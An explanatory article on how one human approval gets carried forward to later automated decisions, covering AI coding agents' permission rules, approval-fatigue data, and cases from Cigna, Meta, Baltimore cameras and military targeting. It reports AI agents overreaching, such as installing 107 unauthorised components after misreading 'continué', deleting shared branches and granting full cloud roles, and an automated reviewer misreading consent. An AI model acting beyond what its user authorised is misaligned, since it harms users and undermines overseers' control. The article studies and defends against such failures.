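# Carrying Forward Human Approval to Later Automated Decisions

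## What it means to carry an approval forward

Carrying an approval forward means treating a person's earlier yes as covering a later decision that the person never reviewed. The practice is older than computers. A bank pays a standing order every month on the strength of one signature, and a company's staff order stationery under a policy that the directors passed years ago. Software has widened the practice, since a program can apply one yes to thousands of cases in a day. Some programs now also choose the actions to which they apply it. These are AI agents: software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, through tools. (The law has an older use of the word. A legal agent is a person with power to act for another, called the principal.)

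An approval is a person's recorded yes to a proposed action, rule or system, and the person who gives it is the approver. An approval's scope is the set of actions, objects, amounts, times and conditions it covers. A standing approval is one whose scope the approver writes to include future actions from the start, as in "pay this landlord £900 on the first of each month until December". A carried-forward approval is any earlier approval that a person or program treats as covering a later decision the approver did not review. Every use of a standing approval therefore carries an approval forward, but many carried-forward approvals were originally given for one thing, with no mention of later decisions.

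Computer security uses narrower terms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. It distinguishes both from what the agent's tools make possible. Access to a payment system lets an agent pay anyone, but it does not determine whom the agent is permitted to pay.

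### The invoice example

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier's £4,000 invoice. This triggers a permission prompt, which stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. A finance manager reads the invoice, approves it and clicks "always allow" for that supplier. The agent then makes 40 more payments to the supplier without asking. The first 39 total £158,000, an average of just over £4,000 each. The last is for £22,000 and goes to a different bank account. The manager's one approval has allowed £180,000 of unreviewed spending, 45 times the amount the manager checked.

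The click stored a supplier's name and an answer. It set no maximum amount, number of payments, bank account or end date. The manager would probably defend most of the 39 payments, because buying more from the same supplier at similar prices is roughly what she had in mind. The £22,000 payment is much harder to connect to any choice she made, but the software allowed it based on the same click.

### Deliberate delegation and coverage nobody chose

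Delegation is deliberate when the approver intends an approval to cover later actions and sets its limits in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of how to do this well. Its example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Reading every reply before it went out would use up the time the agent was meant to save, and checking only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect commitments such as confidentiality. So she writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must come back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

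On this account, she remains answerable for a harmful message she never saw, because she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable means that she owes an explanation, not necessarily that she deserves blame. She must show that her limits were adequate to her role and that she inspected the results in proportion to the risk. Baum and colleagues add that setting limits and keeping logs only as a formality does not count as oversight, and that people should hold off using a system nobody can genuinely oversee. By their standard, the finance manager would have to explain the missing limits more than the last payment.

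An approval can also come to cover more than the user intended without anyone deciding to extend it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty specialists held in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe that in ordinary life, consent to an action is used up once the action happens. A task given to an AI agent has no such clear end. An agent booking a restaurant table may pass the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address. Without a clearly defined scope, consent can spread indefinitely and reach parties the user never meant to deal with.

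The "always allow" click falls between these two situations because the manager chose to let later payments through without deciding how broadly that permission would apply.

### Five routes from one yes to many decisions

A person may approve a rule and leave software to apply it. For example, a library committee votes that readers with three overdue books lose their borrowing rights, and the library's system suspends 600 cards without the committee seeing any reader's file. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules instead of individual actions, and proposes the same approach for AI agents, calling it a "delegation envelope". An action falls inside the envelope only if it passes four tests, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's own requirements. The agent may act alone inside the envelope,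 must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Approving a rule is the route closest to deliberate delegation, though the committee may not have considered a reader who was in hospital when the books fell due.

Other approvals begin as an answer to a single request, which the software stores and applies to later requests that match. If someone taps "always" when a map application requests her location, the phone grants its later requests without asking her again. AI agents keep such answers as permission rules, which are instructions to allow, refuse or ask about later actions that match a pattern. How far an approval extends then depends on what the pattern includes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) criticises the usual arrangement under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, because it grants permission by tool name, regardless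 of the circumstances of the call. Approval to email a financial report to an accountant could therefore let the agent send a different file to a different address.

Similarity is a looser standard than an exact match. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer accepts a claim for a cracked phone screen, and a program then accepts the next two hundred claims that it scores as similar. The handler never said what made the first claim acceptable. It might have been the low price or the clear photograph. The program has to use some criterion, and the handler might reject it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reviews earlier systems, including Janus, a permission assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

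Sometimes a person never approves an action, and the software infers approval from an earlier remark. A traveller tells a voice assistant that a hotel "looks lovely", and the assistant books a room. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, document a case at a university laboratory. The head of the project had decided against installing a software tool, and the AI agent had acknowledged an instruction to stand down. Six hours later the project head shared an article about the tool for discussion and, as they talked, said "continué", a habitual way of saying "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once. It added 107 unauthorised components before the project head noticed and told it to stop. This was overreach, which means that an AI agent acts beyond what the person asked for or allowed. It is a single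 case, and the agent had conflicting instructions and no technical barrier to installing software, so it cannot show how common the error is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar error in a program that vets the actions of the company's coding agent. Most of the misses that its engineers examined happened because the program wrongly took an earlier signal of consent to cover a later action.

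An approval can also stay in place while the thing it covers changes. A parent approves a game for a child's tablet, an update adds chat with strangers, and the tablet still lists the game as approved. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that gain new memories, skills and tools after a user has authorised them. A coding agent with permission to diagnose a failed test might later replace a local test routine with an online service. It would then send data over a network under a permission the user gave its earlier version. The problem can also arise when the agent and its tools stay the same but its task moves from testing a program to releasing it, because its actions then have more serious consequences. Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling, which is the outer limit of what an approval can ever permit, and a list of changes after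 which the approval still holds. Any other change suspends the approval until a person re-approves the agent.

The routes often combine. In the invoice case, a stored approval let through the first 39 payments. The fortieth combined that stored approval with a change in what had been approved, because the supplier's name was the same but the bank account had changed.

### Why organisations do it

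The most obvious reason to carry approvals forward is that people can't approve every decision individually. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. Waiting for approval at every step would also slow an agent to the pace of the person approving. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore favours standing permissions by default for routine tasks with low stakes and easily reversible results. A routine supplier payment may not qualify, because it is often hard to reverse.

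The third reason, and the one with the most data behind it, is that reviewers get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That could mean that most of the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

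Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but carelessness would lower the rate throughout a session and does not readily explain the fall. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

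Fatigue also leads people to carry more approvals forward. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that asking too often leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while asking too seldom leaves outdated permissions in force. Anthropic's usage data fit the first concern, since 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

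Setting rules in advance can reduce the number of approval prompts but let more overreach through. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people were asked about every action.

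In Yan's study, only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 on the spot, having set most of their rules to "ask". The study is therefore weak evidence against carrying approvals forward, and better evidence that people approve bad actions even when software asks them. It also covered only 18 actions, too few to show the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts.

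### Why it strains accountability

All 41 payments in the invoice case trace back to the finance manager, who considered a £4,000 payment to the old account. The last payment was £22,000 to a new account. An auditor who opens its entry will find an approver and a valid permission rule, and may wrongly conclude that she considered that payment.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, traces this kind of gap to a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log could record forty-seven approvals without showing what they led to. Each of the 39 payments may have been unremarkable, but nobody decided that the company should spend £158,000 with this supplier.

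Even a person who sees every case may be an approver in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, including proposals to freeze borrowers' accounts, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours. The book calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having the authority or information to prevent it. It argues that accountability stays with the organisation, though it concedes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation and the reviewer. The finance manager's position is weaker still, because she was shown none of the 40 payments. Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a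 procedure to follow. The manager could have withdrawn her permission at any time, but she received no information showing that she had reason to.

Putting a name on every decision does not solve this by itself. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want a named person behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, since agents keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. A record can provide answerability, but they call the name "decoration" without accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

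The record also has to connect the name with the particular act. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that an agent's possession of a user's credential does not show that the user authorised what the agent did with it. The record should link the user's delegation to the agent's identity, its authority at the time, the action and the result. For the £22,000 payment, the record would lead back to a click on a £4,000 invoice and a permission rule that contained no bank account.

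## How AI agents turn one yes into later permissions

Coding agents store permission rules every day like the hypothetical one behind the £22,000 payment, and their makers publish how these rules work. A coding agent writes and tests programs by running commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Because a command can delete files as well as list them, these agents normally stop and show a permission prompt before running anything that could cause damage.

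### From the prompt to the skipped prompt

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the project's tests with "npm test". According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt shows the command and a short description, and the developer can allow the command once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

If she chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code writes a permission rule into a settings file for the project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. The asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so the rule covers "npm test" with anything added, although she saw the command with nothing added.

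Claude Code then compares each new command with the stored rules. It looks first for a rule that refuses the command, then for one that requires a prompt, then for one that allows it, and follows the first match. A broad refusal therefore overrides a narrower permission. If only her rule matches, the command runs without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, this kind of approval is permanent for that command in that project, while approval to edit files ends with the session (one continuous run of the agent).

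Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, so the developer has a fair chance to notice an asterisk in the rule. She still can't know what later commands will do, because the rule matches their wording, not their effects. For example, "npm test" runs whatever test script the project contains at the time, which may have changed since she approved the command.

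One approval can also create several rules. When a developer approves a line that joins several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. The agent may then run each of those commands separately, even though the developer approved them as a sequence.

Rules can also pass between people. A team can keep permission rules with its shared code, and Claude Code applies them on a new colleague's machine once she confirms that she trusts the folder. The trust prompt lists the rules so she can read them first, and by saying yes she accepts all the "allow" rules at once.

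### What a rule matches and how long it lasts

The narrowest kind of rule matches one exact action. The first version of saved approvals in Duo, GitLab's coding assistant, worked this way. According to GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, Duo recognised an approved action by its hash, a short code computed from the action's exact content. Even a slight change produced a different hash, so the user had to approve the action again. GitLab then planned a wildcard option to approve whole groups of actions, such as everything involving npm.

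Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asks the user to choose how broadly an approval applies. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* gives the example of "git pull --rebase", which brings colleagues' changes into the user's copy of the code. The user can approve that exact command, any "git pull" command, any "git" command, or every command. The "git" option would include commands that delete branches or overwrite a project's history. The user's choice lasts for the session. According to Kiro's documentation, trusting a tool also approves any other requests for it waiting in the same batch, so a user may approve actions she has not read.

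OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compares the start of each command with its stored rules. When a user adds a command to the allowed list, Codex saves it in the user's settings so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex may also suggest how much of the command the rule should match, leaving the user only to confirm it, and OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to review the suggestion carefully. People who write their own rules can include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the rules. Users can also approve a type of action for one session.

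Gemini CLI, Google's agent, can match tool calls by the tool's name, the start of a command or a pattern in the details passed to the tool. Its four modes range from read-only planning to approving everything automatically. According to Google's *Policy engine*, choosing "Allow for all future sessions" extends an approval to the current mode and every more permissive one. A yes given during read-only planning therefore still applies when the agent can change files. Google treats that yes as an intentional decision to trust the tool everywhere, but a user who was only planning may not have considered the other modes.

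GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes Copilot CLI approvals that last for the session and others that Copilot saves, usually for only the current repository or folder. But if a user permanently approves a web address, Copilot adds the whole domain to her settings and allows it in every session. A reset command clears the saved tool approvals for the current location but not for others.

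| Agent | Documentation from | What a saved approval can match | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | An exact command or a command with variable parts; for outside tools, the tool's name | Commands: indefinitely in that repository. File edits: until the session ends |
| Codex | OpenAI | The start of a command | One session, or indefinitely for that user |
| Gemini CLI | Google | A tool's name, the start of a command or a pattern in its details | All future sessions, in the current mode and more permissive ones |
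| Copilot CLI | GitHub | A tool or command; a web domain | One session, or indefinitely in that repository or folder. Web domains: every session |
| Kiro | Kiro | An exact command, a family of commands or all commands; a file, a folder or all files | One session |

These details change quickly. Kiro's third version, for example, also accepts lasting rules that users write in a settings file.

People often decide whether to approve a request based on conditions that such rules do not record. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 82.2% were more likely to grant one in an isolated environment. A rule for "npm test" does not record the task or whether the environment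 is isolated. The survey also found that 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects, but an approval in a user's own Codex settings can apply to both on the same computer.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Of these respondents, 33.6% said they became less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect tiredness.

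### A file search that leaves its folder

*Options, Not Clicks* uses an example to show the weakness of granting permission by tool name. A user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool, expecting it to search /project/sales/. Later in the task, the agent uses the same tool to search /home/, where users keep personal files. No prompt appears, because the stored permission contains only the tool's name. The agent finds sensitive files and sends them out with an email tool that the user has also approved.

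Limiting the rule to the sales project would not prevent this. Some products let a user attach an "Always Allow" rule to one project folder, but the folder only determines when the rule applies. While working on the sales project, the agent can still search the whole home directory without asking. Similarly, when one tool can both list and delete files, permission given for listing also covers deletion.

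The example is hypothetical and applies mainly to outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol requires a product to get the user's consent before using a tool, but it has no way to limit that consent to particular folders or recipients, so each product has to add its own limits. Claude Code's rules for its built-in file tools can specify a folder. For outside tools, according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in a settings file can name a tool or the server that supplies it, and Claude Code skips any such rule that adds other conditions. Gemini CLI can check the details of a tool call, so it could tell the two searches apart, but only if someone writes a rule that specifies the folder.

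### How broad people's rules are

Many users give coding agents wider permission than the person in the file-search example. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule by hand to allow commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow nearly as much, because their rules permit every command that starts an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every "python" command lets the agent run any Python program it can write.

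It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with hand-made rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who made a rule has a stored approval that allows nearly anything. If they are shares of the rule-makers, the figure is lower, but about 24% of all users still have such an approval.

A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, so the agent could act without a stored approval.

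OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic allowed all commands beginning with "python". It recommends narrower rules, such as one for "cargo test", which runs a Rust project's tests, and warns that broad rules often remove the boundary its automated reviewer is supposed to guard.

Broad rules can also take effect again after being suspended. Claude Code suspends them when a user turns on auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most prompts, but it keeps them in the settings file and applies them again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who allowed every Python command in May could restore that permission in November by leaving auto mode, a change that looks unrelated. Narrow rules stay in force in auto mode, and the commands they allow never go to the reviewer.

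### Consent inferred from a conversation

An auditor can at least read the stored pattern in a settings file, but when an agent infers permission from a conversation, the scope depends on how the agent interprets the user's words.

Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a group of computers without confirming whose it was. In a separate case that Anthropic reports, someone asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. In each case, the agent filled in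 the details itself and treated the user's request as permission for the result.

Anthropic's automated reviewer can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

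In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In another, the user had approved a similar action once, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

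With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. The explanation for the misses is more useful than the exact rate. It suggests that better recognition of dangerous commands would not solve the problem, because the reviewer also has to work out what the user agreed to.

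Asking a person each time does not guarantee a better result. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work.

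### Instructions passed to a second agent

Misread consent becomes harder to detect when one agent gives work to another. Coding agents often split a large task among subagents, each of which handles one part. The first agent writes each subagent's instructions, which appear where a user's request normally would. Anthropic warns that the task therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent.

For example, a manager might ask an agent to find out why a weekly report is late. The agent decides that old files are slowing the system down and tells a subagent to delete them. The manager asked only for an explanation, and the first agent chose to delete the files. But anyone who reads only the subagent's record will see an agent following an instruction, so the first agent's choice will look like a request.

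Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original words are still available for comparison. Comparing the two can show that the agent, not the user, chose the deletion.

According to Google, Gemini CLI asks the user by default before passing work to another agent. Subagents on the user's own computer then act without announcing each step, but the software checks each action against the permission rules. These checks stop a subagent from using a forbidden tool, but they cannot establish whether the user wanted particular files deleted. A rule that does not name a specific subagent can also apply to subagents created after the user approved the rule.

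Users may have little chance to catch such errors. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what subagents were doing or which instructions they were using.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach when no permission system stops them. They collected 44 documented cases of overreach and turned them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The request covers reading the forum but not posting the user's code there.

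The researchers ran the tasks in a simulated environment where the agent could complete the work properly but could also take the unauthorised action. They tested four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for running agents. The agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

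The agent completed its task in 6,327 runs, but in 1,209 of them it also took an unauthorised action. An organisation that checked only whether the work was finished would have counted all 1,209 as successes.

Each task also contained some pressure to overreach, and several of the 14 kinds of pressure closely resemble carrying an approval forward. In one, an instruction from an earlier conversation has expired but still seems to apply, although the agent could find evidence that circumstances have changed. In another, a standing preference conflicts with the user's current request. The overall rate covers all 14 kinds, so it does not show how often agents misuse old instructions.

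In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often when the pressure was harmless in origin, such as a vague request (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious text for them to find (17.6%). Defences against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in everyday use. The tasks were built around known failures, which probably raises the rate, but only the unauthorised actions on each task's list counted, which lowers it. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, too short to show what happens to an instruction over weeks. An AI model judged the results and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs. In one disagreement, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it also sent the venues, the cities and a short memo. The human considered this overreach and the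 AI judge did not, which shows that even a simple request can have unclear limits.

Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the framework, the reasoning effort and the area of work. Agents may ask more often on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway, so the difference does not prove that asking prevents overreach. The simulated user answered every question and was instructed to refuse any unauthorised action, whereas a real user might be too busy to answer or might approve a request without reading it.

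## What happened when organisations applied one decision to many cases

Zhang and colleagues measured overreach in a simulation, where it harmed nobody. But organisations have applied single human decisions to thousands of real people, usually with much simpler software than an AI agent. The best-documented cases involve an American health insurer, a social media company and the police in Baltimore. Two military cases, from Gaza and Iran, are far more serious, but the accounts of them come largely from anonymous sources.

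### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. More than a decade ago it adopted PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a list of the tests and procedures it will pay for with each illness. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it with The Capitol Forum in 2023. A former official who helped devise the system told the reporters that some executives thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers had cleared it.

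Software compares each claim with the list. If the diagnosis doesn't match the procedure, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer can refuse a claim on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said 50 claims took about ten seconds. A decision about the list therefore settled each claim, although the signature made it look as if a doctor had considered the patient's case.

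Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February.

A single change to the list could affect thousands of patients. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test that detects nerve damage. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that patients would have a worse experience and might pay more themselves, but it added the test anyway.

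The practice became public through internal spreadsheets that the reporters reviewed and through patients such as Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test, calling it medically unnecessary, although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

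Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx refusals, but said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

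The 1.2-second average is strong evidence that doctors were not reviewing claims individually, but much weaker evidence that the refusals were wrong, since a sound list could produce correct refusals instantly. Successful appeals would help settle this, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress who wrote to the company after the investigation, had to use figures for prior authorisations, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a procedure before the patient has it. Her letter cited a reversal rate of about 80%, according to a later ProPublica report. Nobody has shown that PxDx refusals would be reversed at a similar rate.

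Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The judge later gave Cigna a partial win (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*) but allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint for a fourth time. The case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

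### Meta's image bank

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stores images that its human reviewers have found to break its rules in collections it calls banks. Its Media Matching Service compares users' posts with these banks and can remove any match automatically. A reviewer's decision about one image therefore applies to every copy, whoever posts it.

One of the banks contained a cartoon depicting police violence in Colombia. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's handling of content, found in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that the cartoon did not break Meta's rules and that the company should never have added it. The matching software found and removed copies of the cartoon, causing what the Board called a "mass and disproportionate removal" of the image. The software was working as intended, so better image recognition would only have found more copies.

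At least 215 users appealed Meta's removal of the cartoon, and 98% of them won. About 210 people therefore had the decision reversed, while four or five lost their appeals over the same image. The figures do not show how many people had a post removed and never appealed.

Meta's appeals process dealt with individual posts, so each successful appeal restored one person's post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger the next removal. Meta had been receiving evidence for some time that the cartoon was there by mistake, but the Oversight Board found that Meta did not remove it until the Board selected one user's case.

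Meta then accepted that the post was harmless and restored it, along with other copies that its banks had removed. The Board recommended a limit on how long a questionable entry can stay in a bank after someone identifies it for another review. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that some teams were building ways to flag such entries, and that it was testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses patterns in appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. The sweep would address the fault directly, but Meta said the tool was at an early stage.

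### Baltimore's camera tickets

Baltimore issued red-light camera tickets in the name of a police officer who was dead. Each ticket carried a sworn statement that an officer had reviewed the images and confirmed a violation, and software printed the officer's signature.

Officer James Fowler died in September 2010, but his signature appeared on tickets issued as late as January 2011, according to Reason's *Death Can't Stop Him*. The local station WBAL-TV reported about 2,000 such tickets in *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011).

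The mistake surfaced by chance, since anyone unfamiliar with the police force would have seen an ordinary signature. Kushnir (2011), in *Baltimore Red-Light Camera Tickets Verified by Dead Police Officer*, relays the station's account that a driver who had received a $75 ticket knew a retired police officer, who recognised the name and knew that Fowler was dead.

Techdirt's *Dead Baltimore Cop Signed and 'Certified' Red Light Camera Tickets* (2011) reports that the police blamed a "computer glitch" and insisted that officers had reviewed the tickets. According to Autoblog (2011), city officials told WBAL-TV that drivers had simply received the wrong notice. A reader of the legal blog Overlawyered (2011) quoted the police department as saying that it "does not blanket approve citations".

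If the police were right, a living officer checked every photograph but the software printed the wrong name, so the tickets were properly reviewed but falsely certified. If the police were wrong, one officer's stored signature appeared on tickets that nobody had reviewed. The tickets fit both accounts, a serious fault in documents meant to prove that someone checked the photographs.

A later case from the city's speed cameras is harder to explain as a printing error. In 2012, a lawyer named Doty received a $40 speeding ticket although the camera's images showed his car standing still. According to an account reposted in Neatorama's *Speeding Ticket for an Idling Car* (2012), the city's contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, said each possible violation went through two layers of review. A police officer then had to approve it, swearing "based on inspection of the recorded images" that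 the car was going at least 12 miles an hour over the limit. An analysis by the Maryland General Assembly confirms that state law requires a signed statement of this kind.

The city solicitor, George Nilson, told the ABA Journal that speed cameras sometimes need recalibrating and that large vehicles driving past can distort their measurements. He had no personal knowledge of Doty's ticket. His explanation might account for the camera's false reading, but not for an officer's sworn statement that the images supported it. The ticket shows that a valid signature from a living officer did not guarantee that the officer had inspected the images, though one ticket can't show how often officers signed without looking.

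The city dismissed Doty's ticket. It later planned to void about 6,000 speed-camera tickets, worth about $300,000, according to ABA Journal's *Judge nixes tickets for lack of evidence*. By then the city had fallen out with Xerox and said it no longer had the evidence to prove the violations. Xerox said it had handed over everything the city needed.

### Israel's Lavender target lists

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had approved the use of computer-generated target lists in Gaza after checking only a sample of the names. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

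According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave general permission to use the system's lists. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

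The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account on the most important point, whether a person properly considered each name. The figures for the sample and the 20 seconds come only from the officers.

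If their account is right, the army treated a test of the list as approval of the names on it. Checking a sample can show roughly how often a list is wrong, but not which of the unchecked names are wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

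US intelligence had earlier classified the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the neighbouring base, apparently finished by 2017. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating that database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

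Staff then entered the old classification, along with other possible targets, into Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Preparing a target list used to take hours, but people involved in the Pentagon's investigation said Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The school became a recommended target for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

In Minab, unlike in the other cases, commanders approved the strikes shortly before they took place. But they relied on an old finding that the school was a military building, and later reviews made that finding look more recent than the facts behind it.

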